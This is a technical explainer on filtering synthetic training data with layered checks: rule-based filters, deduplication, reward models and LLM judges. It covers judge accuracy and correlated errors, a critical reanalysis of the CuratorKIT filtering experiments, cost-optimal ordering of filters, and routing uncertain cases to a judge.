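All of these errors can occur in a judge whose verdicts look sensible. To find out how often the judge is right, the developer needs gold labels:

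1. Draw a random sample from the responses that reach the judge, before it rejects any.
2. Have people grade the sample by the same criteria, without showing them the judge's verdicts. At least two people should grade some of the same responses.
3. Use part of the sample to improve the judge's prompt, and set the rest aside.
4. Run the final prompt once on the responses set aside, and calculate precision, recall and defect recall.
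5. Repeat the calculation for each type of task and each generator.

The sample needs enough bad responses to estimate defect recall precisely. If it contains 100 bad responses and the judge rejects 55 of them, the true defect recall could plausibly be from 45 to 65 percent.

The simple rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If 90 percent of the pool is good, a judge that accepts everything agrees with people 90 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

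κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the people agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. The judge that accepts everything has a kappa of 0. The layer in the table of 1,000 responses near the start agrees with the gold labels on 760 of them. Chance alone would produce agreement on 54.4 percent (0.72 × 0.6 + 0.28 × 0.4), so kappa is 0.47.

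Norman and colleagues report that judges with about 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. If chance agreement were one in three, as they suggest, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The gap is larger than chance explains because their agreement figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie.

Their results also show why developers need to test a judge on their own kind of data. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records preferences, but was near the bottom on JudgeBench, which tests correctness. Claude Opus 4.6 was in the top three on both. The researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so these judges might do better in normal use.

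A judge should not be tested on data it generated. *RankJudge* (2026) ranks 21 judges on generated conversations. GPT-5.5 fell from second place to seventh when another model generated the conversations, and Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third when it generated them.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) points out that overall accuracy can hide a judge's specific biases. Three of the four judges in that study had a length bias. By contrast, Norman and colleagues found almost no relation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one prompt.

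Human annotators also disagree with each other. Awuni and colleagues found that two of their annotators gave the same label to only 266 of 400 comparisons. When annotators disagree this often, the developer should first make the criteria clearer, because no judge can match both annotators where their labels differ.

### When two judges agree

Some developers check their judge against another model instead of against people. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) describes training data for agents that delegate work to other agents and decide which files and tools each may use. GLM-5.2, which was also the default model for generating the data, judged 4,413 trajectories (complete records of an agent's work) and passed 2,871. To assess the judge's reliability, the researchers had GPT-6 Sol apply the same criteria to 100 trajectories from the unfiltered pool. The two models agreed on 91 percent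 of overall decisions.

This is far more than chance would produce. If both models passed 65 percent of trajectories, as the filter did overall, they would agree on about 55 percent by chance, and kappa would be 0.80. This suggests that replacing GLM-5.2 with GPT-6 Sol would change few decisions. With only 100 trajectories, the true agreement rate could plausibly be between 84 and 95 percent.

But the check had no human labels, so it doesn't show how many decisions were correct. On each of the nine trajectories where the models disagreed, one was right and the other wrong. On the other 91, both were right or both were wrong. Their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 4.5 to 95.5 percent. An accuracy near the bottom of that range is implausible for capable models, but 80 percent is compatible with 91 percent agreement because both models can make the same mistake. For example,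 both might accept a report with a plausible but incorrect total because neither recalculated it.

Human labels for the same 100 trajectories would have shown where the judges agreed on a wrong decision. If labelling all 100 is too expensive, the developer should still label some on which the judges agree. Checking only the nine disagreements would show which judge is better on those cases, but would miss every error the two share.

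## What each layer catches that the others miss

The table compares the four layers on seven common faults. Entries marked M are based on measurements, and those marked I are inferred from how the layer works.

| Fault | Rule-based check | Deduplication | Reward model | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truncation | Catches (I) | Misses (I) | Partly catches (I) | Partly catches (M) |
| Near-copy | Misses (I) | Catches (I) | Misses (I) | Misses when it reads one response at a time (I) |
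| Unsupported claim | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Mostly misses (I) | Catches many with the source, few without it (M) |
| Wrong final answer | Catches if it has a correct reference (M) | Misses (I) | Catches most, but rejects many right answers (M) | Partly catches (M) |
| Poor writing | Misses, apart from repetition (I) | Misses (I) | Catches (I) | Partly catches (M) |
| Ambiguous question | Misses (I) | Misses (I) | Mostly misses (I) | Partly catches (M) |
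| Polished but empty answer | Mostly misses (I) | Misses (I) | Often favours it (M) | Often favours it (M) |

### Faults that code finds more reliably

LLM judges can miss very simple faults. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which judges graded responses that were only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase that opens a line of reasoning. Llama 3 70B approved these responses 80.6 percent of the time on average, and OpenAI's o1 approved them 6.0 percent of the time. A minimum-length rule would have removed the single-symbol responses.

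Rule-based checks also do better when a problem has a known answer. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, according to the same survey. An LLM judge rejected 16.2 percent of correct answers and accepted 33.6 percent of wrong ones. On other data, the reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of correct ones.

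LLM judges tend to err by accepting wrong solutions. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, 60 to 65 percent of the three best judges' errors were wrong solutions marked as correct. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) attributes part of this tendency to judges accepting wrong answers that they would have given themselves.

Code can find every response that hit the token limit by checking its token count. How well an LLM judge detects truncation depends on whether it compares two responses or grades one at a time. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), five judges compared a complete response with a cut-off version and chose the complete one 88 to 100 percent of the time. Grading one at a time was less reliable in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, where five judges scored 35 responses that had hit the token limit and 365 that had not. On a scale from 0 to 1, the truncated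 responses scored 0.17 to 0.68 lower for following instructions, but their completeness scores differed from the others' by less than 0.06, and GPT-6.1 Sol rated them slightly more complete. Nearly all the truncated responses had also drifted into repeated or invented text, so a clean cut could be even harder for a judge to notice.

A reward model may depend little on how a response ends. In *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025), reward models trained on only the first half of each response did about as well on a standard benchmark as those trained on full responses.

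### Faults that take a reader

A judge can reliably detect an unsupported claim only if it sees the source. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) gives the example of a user who asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The assistant replied that its retrieved passages did not contain the cost, although one gave a price range per square foot. A judge that saw only the answer found no error in three attempts. The same judge flagged the error when it was also given the passages.

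On a benchmark of such claims, giving three judges the source raised their balanced accuracy from between 0.565 and 0.587 to between 0.775 and 0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and defect recall, and guessing gives 0.5. The most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest, but it scored lower without the source than the cheapest did with it.

Judges have been surprisingly poor at penalising bad writing. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues, 2024) tested five judges by inserting 22 kinds of fault into good answers. On average the judges missed more than half of the faults, and they had trouble even with spelling and grammar mistakes. Sometimes a judge described the fault in its explanation but left the score unchanged. Current judges probably do better.

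Reward models and LLM judges both tend to overrate answers that sound good but contain little. The reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested favoured vague answers more than people did, and so did three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These judges also chose the flattering version of an answer 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people. Adding a judge after a reward model may therefore do little to correct this unless the judge's rubric requires specific content.

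There is less evidence on ambiguous questions. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025), deleting the question generally changed reward scores less than deleting other parts of the input. A reward model whose scores depend so little on the question is unlikely to detect ambiguity in it.

### An experiment with two filters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues directly tested whether two filters reject different responses. They took 1,500 passages, 500 each from commercial contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters each wrote about 8,000 question-answer pairs from these passages. The researchers injected defects into about 20 percent of the pairs. Some answers contradicted the passage, some relied on what the model had learned in training instead of the passage, some did not suit the subject area, and some pairs had a poor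 question.

In the first filter, an LLM judge checked the claims in each answer for faithfulness to the passage the generator had used, and the answer needed a score of 0.8 to pass. In the second, the judge scored the question and answer for general quality without seeing the passage, and the pass mark was 0.7.

The second filter, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues call a "reward gate" in their paper on CuratorKIT, is a prompted judge with a preference rubric, not a trained reward model that outputs a single score. The judge rates qualities such as helpfulness, honesty and depth, and the filter averages the ratings. The experiment therefore compares two prompts given to the same judge. A trained reward model might overlap with the faithfulness filter more or less than the reward gate did.

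The researchers also ran the filters on FaithDial, a benchmark with 3,507 labelled responses. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), for judges of three sizes.

| Filter | 14B judge | 27B judge | 35B judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, exact source | 0.494 | 0.594 | 0.614 |
| Faithfulness, source found again by search | 0.514 | 0.573 | 0.590 |
| Single overall score ("oracle holistic") | 0.489 | 0.569 | 0.599 |
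| Quality rubric only | 0.291 | 0.185 | 0.184 |

Keeping the exact source helped the two larger judges, but only by about 0.02. With the 35B judge, the quality rubric kept just 14 percent of the faithful responses, which made it useless for this purpose. The faithfulness filter kept 64 percent, but 41 percent of everything it kept was unfaithful. CheckEval, a checklist method, did better, with an F1 of 0.672 for the same judge and exact source, though it used a different pass mark.

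### Which defects the filters found

The next table shows the reported percentage of injected defects rejected before any repair. Each cell gives the 14B judge's result first and the 35B judge's second.

| Defect | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the source | 20.3 / 29.5 | 82.3 / 83.1 | 89.0 / 89.9 |
| Answers from memory | 17.3 / 34.0 | 47.6 / 49.5 | 77.1 / 78.4 |
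| Does not suit the subject area | 26.7 / 37.3 | 85.8 / 82.1 | 88.0 / 85.4 |
| Poor question | 23.8 / 26.3 | 34.2 / 31.3 | 42.4 / 28.1 |

The figures for the smallest generator may be low because it often failed to produce the requested defect, such as a contradiction, so the judge had nothing to detect.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that poor questions get past both filters, but their other results cast doubt on this. For the 1.7B generator and 14B judge, the table gives a recall of 23.8 percent for poor questions, but recall for the pipeline with repair is 74.4 percent. Repair only acts on pairs that a filter has already rejected, so it can't explain the increase. The lower figures probably describe the faithfulness filter alone, in which case the quality filter caught many of the poor questions.

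### Are the rejections "largely disjoint"?

The researchers say that the two filters reject largely disjoint sets of pairs, and that both are therefore necessary. They support this with the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of rejections (pairs in both sets divided by pairs in either). These are the results for the 35B judge, with rejections as a percentage of the whole corpus:

| | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
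|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected by the faithfulness filter only | 7.3% | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| Rejected by the quality filter only | 32.3% | 38.6% | 36.6% |
| Rejected by both | 18.4% | 21.6% | 17.8% |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.317 | 0.324 | 0.284 |

In the same figures for the 1.7B generator, the faithfulness filter removed a further 7.3 percent of the corpus beyond what the quality filter rejected. It rejected 25.7 percent in total, and the quality filter also rejected 72 percent of those pairs (18.4/25.7). That share was 77 percent for the 4B generator and 68 percent for the 8B generator. If the filters had been independent, these shares would have equalled the quality filter's overall rejection rates, which were 51, 60 and 54 percent. The filters therefore agreed more often than they would have by chance.

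The Jaccard similarity between the two filters' sets of rejected pairs is low because the quality filter rejected about twice as many pairs as the faithfulness filter. For the 1.7B generator, the rejection rates were 50.7% and 25.7%, so the similarity would have been only 0.51 even if the quality filter had rejected every pair that the faithfulness filter did. Independent filters would have given 0.21. The observed value was 0.32, which is more overlap than independent filters would produce, so "largely disjoint" is misleading. Most rejected pairs failed only one filter, usually the quality filter.

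The results for the 14B judge show how differently the two measures can behave. That judge applied the quality rubric less strictly, and the quality filter rejected only about half of what the faithfulness filter did. Jaccard similarity, at 0.23 to 0.31, hardly changed. (One published row for this judge adds up to 110 percent. The other figures imply that its faithfulness-only share should be 10.3 percent instead of 20.5. The CuratorKIT paper also labels the 35B results as 14B.)

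With the 35B judge, removing the faithfulness filter would restore 6.5 to 8.5 percent of the corpus, or roughly 550 to 680 pairs per generator. Excluding those pairs may be well worth it, but the paper doesn't report how many were defective. The overlap also affects which filter should run first.

### What a shared judge does to the overlap

Using one model for both filters probably increases both measures of overlap. A judge's general impression of a response can affect the score it gives on every criterion, which is known as the halo effect. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o's ratings for correctness, completeness and style mostly rose and fell together. Some of this correlation reflects real quality, because good answers often do well on all three. People show the halo effect too, and on two sets of essays in *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), no LLM judge showed a stronger one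 than the more affected of two human raters. The usual precaution, described in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), is to ask about each criterion in a separate call. The two filters in the Qwen experiment already used separate prompts.

A shared judge can also miss the same defects under both prompts. Neither measure of overlap reveals this, because a defective response that passes both filters is in neither set of rejections. Overlap can therefore be low even when both filters miss many of the same defects.

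Replacing one judge with a model from another company helps less than might be expected. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human annotators. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Kohli expresses the overlap as an effective number of votes,

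n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the nine judges are worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent. These were difficult items on which people often disagree, but the effective number was also about two on a test of choosing the better response.

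### Repairing rejected pairs

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tried to repair the pairs that failed. When a pair failed the faithfulness filter, their program regenerated the answer at different temperatures or with a stricter instruction to use only the passage. It could also rewrite the question. When an answer failed the quality filter, the program rewrote it once to address the weakness the judge had identified. The comparison method generated a new answer from the original prompt, up to five times. The 14B judge graded all the results below.

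| | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs kept, filtering only | 57.9% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Pairs kept, plain retrying | 68.4% | 73.6% | 72.2% |
| Pairs kept, repair | 71.6% | 85.8% | 88.5% |
| Reported defect recall, plain retrying | 53.5% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| Reported defect recall, repair | 67.0% | 81.2% | 89.3% |

Across the three generators, repair raised the number of accepted pairs from 14,047 to 19,940, a 42 percent increase. The gain was largest for the 8B generator, presumably because it was better at following the repair instructions.

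Repair's reported advantage in defect recall is doubtful. For the 8B generator, the paper says that the repair pipeline rejected 89.3 percent of the pairs with injected defects and 29.3 percent of the others. If a fifth of the pairs had injected defects, that would be 41 percent of the corpus. This is close to the 42 percent that the filters rejected before repair, but the pipeline finally discarded only 11.5 percent. The same calculation for plain retrying gives 27 percent, close to the 28 percent that it finally discarded. The paper therefore seems to compare rejections before repair with rejections after retrying, which doesn't show that repair leaves fewer defects in the data.

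Passing the filter is also weak evidence that a repaired answer is good. The same judge criticised the original answer and graded the rewrite, so the generator may have learned only how to pass that judge. The rewrite did not go back through the faithfulness filter, so any unsupported claim it introduced would have stayed in.

### Small gains after training

The researchers then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on each version of the data and tested each resulting model on 1,400 new instructions. They used ROUGE-L to measure word overlap with reference answers.

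| Training data | 1.7B generator | 4B generator | 8B generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 0.523 | 0.558 | 0.573 |
| Faithfulness filter | 0.537 | 0.554 | 0.576 |
| Quality filter | 0.537 | 0.560 | 0.567 |
| Both filters | 0.539 | 0.561 | 0.576 |
| Both filters and repair | 0.538 | 0.560 | 0.559 |

Using both filters added 0.016 for the smallest generator and 0.003 for the other two. Either filter alone produced nearly all of the smallest generator's gain, which weakens the case that both are necessary. Switching from the smallest generator to the largest added 0.051 without any filtering. With the 8B generator, the repaired data did worse than the unfiltered data.

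The researchers say that differences of 0.002 to 0.010 could be noise. Most versions had only about 3,000 training examples, and ROUGE-L scores may not reflect an improvement in accuracy that barely changes the wording. Other experiments provide more evidence on whether filtering improves the trained model.

### Measuring overlap in another pipeline

A pipeline's ordinary logs don't show overlap, because later layers never see what earlier layers rejected. To measure it, the developer has to run the layers separately:

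1. Draw a random sample from the response pool before any filtering.
2. Run every layer on every response in the sample, including responses that another layer has rejected, and record each verdict.
3. For each layer, count the responses that it alone rejected.
4. For each pair of layers, calculate the share of each layer's rejections that the other also rejected. Compare this with the other layer's overall rejection rate, which is the share to expect if the two are independent.
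5. Have people label some of each layer's unique rejections, and some responses that every layer passed.

The developer should run deduplication on the whole pool and then look up the verdicts for the sampled responses, because a sampled response's near-copy may not be in the sample. If a response has only one near-copy, a 1 percent sample that includes the response has only about a 1 percent chance of including the copy too. Best-of-N selection likewise needs all the responses to each sampled prompt.

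Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 responses:

| Rejected by | Responses | Share that people label as faulty or redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks only | 40 | 90% |
| Deduplication only | 90 | 80% |
| Reward model only | 60 | 20% |
| LLM judge only | 50 | 70% |
| Two or more layers | 160 | 95% |
| No layer | 600 | 10% |

A layer's unique rejections are the responses that would return if the developer removed only that layer. Removing the reward model would bring back 60 responses, 48 of them good, so this layer needs a lower threshold or may not be worth keeping. Adding two layers' counts doesn't give the effect of removing both, because responses rejected by both layers and no others would also return. The last row shows that about 60 faulty responses passed every layer, which no measure of overlap would have revealed.

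Injecting defects takes less work than labelling by hand, and it shows which kinds of defect each layer misses. But it can make a filter's rejections look more trustworthy than they are if defects are more common in the test than in real data. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) estimates that 63 percent of the best judge's warnings would be correct if 5 percent of cases contained a defect, but only 25 percent if 1 percent did. At the 20 percent rate used in the Qwen experiment, about 89 percent of the same judge's warnings would be correct.

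## Putting the layers in order: cost, rejection rate and dependence

A developer can run every layer on the same sample of responses to measure how often each one rejects, then use those rates and the cost of each layer to work out the cheapest order.

### What an order costs

Suppose that layer 1 costs c₁ per response and has a pass rate of p₁, and likewise for the other layers. Every response goes through the first layer, but only a share p₁ reaches the second, and only p₁p₂ reaches the third. If the layers' verdicts are independent, the expected cost per response in the pool is

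E = c₁ + p₁c₂ + p₁p₂c₃ + …

Here are three layers with made-up but plausible figures. One unit of cost is one reward-model call.

| Layer | Cost c | Pass rate p | c / (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checks | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward model | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| LLM judge | 20 | 0.7 | 66.7 |

In this order the cost is 0.01 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.45 × 20 = 9.91 per response. In the reverse order it is 20 + 0.7 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.01, or about 20.70. Either order keeps 31.5 percent of responses (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.7).

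The judge's position accounts for nearly all of the difference. Running the reward model before the rules raises the cost only from 9.91 to about 10.01, but running the judge before the reward model raises it to 18.64.

If each response also costs 10 units to generate, the developer spends a total of 19.91 units per response and keeps 31.5 percent of them, so each kept response costs about 63 units, compared with about 97 if the layers are reversed. Generation costs the same in every order, so it doesn't affect which order is cheapest, but it makes heavy rejection expensive. Without the reward model, the other two layers would keep 63 percent of the pool at about 44 units per kept response, so the reward model has to improve the data enough to justify the extra 19 units per kept response.

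### Why sorting by c/(1 − p) is cheapest

The last column of the table is the amount a layer spends for each response it rejects. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove that running independent filters from the lowest value of c/(1 − p) to the highest minimises the expected cost. The proof swaps neighbouring filters:

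1. Take two neighbouring layers, A and B, and let s be the share of the pool that reaches them.
2. Running A before B costs s(c_A + p_A·c_B). Running B before A costs s(c_B + p_B·c_A).
3. The swap doesn't affect the cost of any other layer. Earlier layers see the same responses as before, and a share s·p_A·p_B reaches the later ones in both cases.
4. A should therefore go first if c_A + p_A·c_B ≤ c_B + p_B·c_A. This rearranges to c_A(1 − p_B) ≤ c_B(1 − p_A), which is the same as c_A/(1 − p_A) ≤ c_B/(1 − p_B).
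5. Any order that is not sorted by this ratio has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round. Swapping such a pair never raises the cost, and repeated swaps lead to the sorted order, so no other order can be cheaper.

Paranjape and colleagues relate this rule to a 1956 result by W. E. Smith on scheduling jobs on a single machine, where the job with the least processing time per unit of importance goes first. A layer's cost corresponds to processing time, and its rejection rate corresponds to importance.

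Database researchers needed a similar rule once users could put their own slow functions into queries. In *Predicate Migration* (1993), Hellerstein and Stonebraker pointed out that the usual query planning methods treated tests that used these functions as if they took almost no time. A common remedy is to rank each test by (p − 1)/c and run the tests from lowest rank to highest, which gives the same order as ascending c/(1 − p).

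Paranjape and colleagues also simulated the rule. In each of 500 runs, they drew 50 filters with random costs and pass rates and compared the rule's order with two simpler ones, cheapest-first and strictest-first. The rule's order had the lowest cost in every run. Cheapest-first was consistently worse but fairly stable, while strictest-first was occasionally extremely expensive. The simulated filters were independent, as the proof assumes, so the results don't show how well the rule works on real filters.

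### When cheapest-first goes wrong

Suppose a small classifier costs 0.5 units per response and rejects 2 percent of responses, while a reward model costs 1 unit and rejects 50 percent. Running the classifier first costs an average of 0.5 + 0.98 × 1 = 1.48 units per response. Running the reward model first costs 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 units. The reward model should therefore run first even though it costs more per response, because it costs 2 units per rejection, compared with 25 for the classifier.

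Sorting by rejection rate alone can also give the wrong order. Suppose a judge costs 20 units per response and rejects 60 percent, while the rules cost 0.01 units and reject 10 percent. Running the rules first costs an average of 18.01 units per response, compared with just over 20 if the judge runs first.

The ratio also shows whether adding a layer lowers the total cost. Let L be the expected cost of everything after the layer. Adding the layer changes the total from L to c + pL, which lowers it only if c/(1 − p) is less than L. Putting the classifier in front of a judge that costs 20 raises the total from 20 to 20.1, so the developer should keep the classifier only if it catches faults that the judge misses.

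### Layers that reject the same responses

Real layers are rarely independent. CuratorKIT's two LLM filters, for example, often rejected the same pairs. The cost formula still works if each layer's pass rate is measured on the responses that reach it, but those rates then depend on the order of the layers. A judge that passes 70 percent of responses after a reward model may pass a far smaller share when it runs first, so a developer can't rely on pass rates logged under the current order to choose a new one.

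With only two layers, the overlap makes no difference to the best order, because the cost of running A before B depends only on A's pass rate over the whole pool. It starts to matter with three. Suppose three layers each cost 1 unit and run on a pool of 1,000 responses:

- A rejects 400.
- B rejects 380, of which A also rejects 360.
- C rejects 250, of which A also rejects 50.

Sorting by rejection rate gives the order A, B, C. B then removes only 20 of the 600 responses that A passed, so the cost is 1 + 0.6 + 0.58 = 2.18 per response. If C runs before B, it removes 200 of those 600, and the cost falls to 1 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 2.00.

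The loss can be much larger. *Adaptive Ordering of Pipelined Stream Filters* (Babu, Motwani and colleagues, 2004) gives an example with n filters of equal cost. All but one reject the same 51 percent of items, and the remaining filter rejects the other 49 percent. A method that assumes independence puts the remaining filter at the end because its rejection rate is slightly lower. Each item then goes through 0.49n + 0.51 filters on average, which is 5.41 for ten filters. Running that filter second reduces the average to 1.49 for any n.

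Babu and colleagues use a greedy method that avoids this mistake:

1. Run first the layer with the highest rejection rate per unit of cost.
2. Set aside everything it rejects, and measure the other layers again on what remains.
3. Run next the layer that now has the highest rejection rate per unit of cost.
4. Repeat until every layer has a place.

The method doesn't always find the best order. Munagala, Babu and colleagues (2005), in *The pipelined set cover problem*, describe ordering correlated filters as NP-hard, which means no known algorithm solves every case in manageable time as the number of filters grows. They treat each filter as the set of items it rejects, so the task becomes covering all the rejectable items at the lowest cost. *Approximation Algorithms and LP Relaxations for Scheduling Problems* (2020) describes the greedy choice as the set that covers the most new weight per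 unit of cost.

Munagala and colleagues prove that the greedy order never costs more than four times as much as the best order. According to *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor, even when all the filters cost the same, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. But the factor approaches four only when there are very many filters. Babu and colleagues give a limit of 2.35 for 20 filters, and in their experiments the greedy method usually found the best order.

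The hardness result matters little for a typical pipeline, which has few enough layers to compare every order. Four layers have 24 possible orders and eight have 40,320. If the developer has every layer's verdict on every response in a sample, a short program can compute the cost of each order and pick the lowest.

### When pass rates change

Pass rates shift when the developer changes the generator or the mix of prompts. The database system that Babu and colleagues built keeps its estimates current by running the remaining filters on a random sample of the items a filter has just rejected. Accepted items need no extra work because they have already been through every filter. The system keeps recent results in a moving window and changes the order when a later filter would reject more items per unit of time than the one before it. To avoid repeatedly swapping two nearly equal filters, it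 can wait until the difference exceeds a set margin.

One order may not suit every response. When a database query contains several yes-or-no questions for an LLM, *Larch* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders the questions separately for each row. A small model uses embeddings of the row and each question to predict how likely the row is to pass, and a second step calculates the cheapest order. The small model learns from each LLM answer while the query runs. *Larch* reduced total token costs by 6 to 30 percent compared with existing methods, some of which estimate one pass rate per question from a sample.

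The prediction step matters because raw embedding similarity is a poor guide to the answer. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the question was whether a government report covers military activities, and the reports most similar to the question all received a "no". For response filtering, a similar method might learn to run unit tests first on code and a fact-checking judge first on medical answers.

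### Steps whose order changes the result

If every layer passes or rejects each response individually, the final dataset contains exactly the responses that pass all the layers, whatever order they run in. This assumes that each layer would give the same verdict whenever it ran, which may not hold for a judge that uses random sampling. The order still affects how much compute the filtering takes and which layer is logged as rejecting a response. For example, a truncated response is logged as a rule rejection if the rules run first, but may be logged as a judge rejection if the judge runs first.

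Best-of-N selection is different because it compares responses. Suppose the generator writes four responses to a prompt:

| Response | Reward score | Judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | Fail |
| 2 | 1.8 | Pass |
| 3 | 0.9 | Pass |
| 4 | 0.4 | Fail |

If the pipeline selects the top-scored response, response 1, before judging, the judge rejects it and the prompt is left with no response. If the judge goes first, responses 2 and 3 pass and the reward model picks response 2. With the figures used above, selecting first takes 24 units and judging first takes 82.

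A third procedure gives the same result as judging first but uses fewer units. The reward model scores all four responses, and the judge then evaluates them from the highest score down until one passes. In this example, the judge evaluates two responses and the total is 44 units. The next table gives averages over many prompts, assuming that the judge passes 70 percent of responses regardless of their score and that generating each response takes 10 units.

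| Procedure | Judge calls per prompt | Prompts with a response left | Total cost per kept response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select the best, then judge it | 1 | 70% | 91 |
| Judge all four, then select the best | 4 | 99% | 124 |
| Judge from the top score down | 1.4 | 99% | 73 |

Selecting the top-scored response before running the judge costs the least per prompt, but it wastes all four responses whenever the judge rejects the selected one. It also loses more of the hard prompts, because their top-scored response is more likely to be wrong.

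Deduplicating before judging can also discard a correct response and keep a flawed one. For example, two solutions to a mathematics problem may be nearly identical except for an error in the last line of the first. If deduplication runs first and keeps the first copy, the judge then rejects it and no solution remains. If the judge runs first, the correct copy survives, but the judge has to read both. It takes less computation to deduplicate first, record which near-copies each kept response replaced, and send the next one to the judge if the kept response fails. Exact copies are safe to remove early because the judge would be reading the same text each time.

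A rule that keeps the top quarter of the pool also depends on what ran before it. It keeps 250 of 1,000 responses, but if an earlier layer has removed 200 truncated responses, it keeps only 200 of the remaining 800, even if none of the truncated responses would have reached the top quarter.

### CuratorKIT's layout

The CuratorKIT library puts some of its filters before generation and others after it. Three steps clean the source texts before any model writes from them, always in the same order:

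1. A check for passwords and access keys rejects any text that contains one.
2. A second step replaces names, email addresses and other personal data with invented ones.
3. A toxicity filter rejects harmful text.

Filtering texts before generation avoids writing responses from unusable ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues order the three steps from least to most computation, which doesn't always minimize the total. The second step replaces personal data and rejects nothing, so sorting by c/(1 − p) would put it last. But the toxicity filter may send uncertain texts to an outside company's model. Replacing personal data before that filter runs keeps the data on the developer's computers, which is a better reason to put this step second than the amount of computation it needs.

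After generation, CuratorKIT uses one LLM filter to check each answer against its source, a second to score its general quality, and then a diversity filter to remove near-duplicates. In the experiment with Qwen judges, the cheaper order of the two LLM filters depended on the judge, assuming both filters cost the same per call. The quality filter was stricter with the 35B judge, so running it first would take 1.49 calls per pair for the smallest generator, instead of 1.74 in CuratorKIT's order. With the 14B judge, CuratorKIT's order was cheaper because the source filter was stricter.

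The diversity filter compares each answer only with those it has already accepted. Since it runs last, an answer that failed an earlier filter can't cause the removal of a good near-copy. The result still depends on the order in which answers arrive. If B resembles both A and C, which differ from each other, the filter keeps A and C when A arrives first, but keeps only B when B arrives first.

### Sending only the unclear cases to a judge

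In the pipelines so far, a cheap layer can reject a response early, but every response it passes still goes on to the judge. Two-threshold routing also lets the cheap model accept responses without the judge. CuratorKIT's toxicity filter works this way. A small classifier called Detoxify scores a text on six kinds of toxicity, and the filter uses the highest score:

- Below 0.1, it accepts the text.
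- Above 0.5, it rejects the text.
- In between, it can ask an LLM judge to decide.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest raising the lower threshold to 0.2 for medical, legal or social science texts, which often discuss sensitive subjects without being toxic.

If the cheap model costs c_s per text, the judge costs c_J, and a share m of texts falls between the thresholds and goes to the judge, the average cost per text is c_s + m·c_J. Routing saves money when c_s is less than (1 − m)·c_J. For example, if the cheap model costs 1, the judge costs 20 and a quarter of the texts go to the judge, the average is 6, compared with 20 for judging every text.

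Routing makes sense only if the first model and the judge check for the same property, as Detoxify and the judge do with toxicity. A reward model and a fact-checking judge check for different properties, so if a high reward score let a response skip the judge, a fluent but false answer such as response D in the winter example could enter the training data.

### When routing saves money

Two studies from November 2026 measured routing on yes-or-no questions about documents. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, compared four systems on ten collections with 254,369 records in total. Each system had to agree with a large model on at least 95 percent of records while sending it as few as possible. These are the averages with Qwen models:

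| System | Records settled without the large model | Runs that met the 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 83% | 98.2% |
| BARGAIN | 49% | 98.8% |
| ScaleDoc | 51% | 85.0% |
| Task Cascade | 79% | 8 of 10 |

The results behind these averages differ widely between collections. LOTUS decided 98 percent of a set of game reviews with its small model alone, but only 17 percent of a set of film scripts, where the question was whether the protagonist makes a critical decision based on false information.

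Settling more records with the small model doesn't always save more money, because the small model has to process every record and the system also needs labels from the large model to set its thresholds. In this test, the small Qwen model cost $0.08 per million input tokens and the large one $0.29. At those prices, if the large model labels a tenth of the records for calibration, the small model has to settle roughly 30 percent of the rest for routing to break even. LOTUS settled more records than BARGAIN on all ten collections, but its token cost was higher on four.

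Task Cascade had the highest overhead. It uses an LLM agent to write simpler questions that might decide a record early, and building and testing these for one original question took 1.6 to 40 hours. Its total token cost was 2.9 to 12.3 times that of sending every record to the large model. A developer who used the same rubric on a much larger pool could spread the building cost over more responses.

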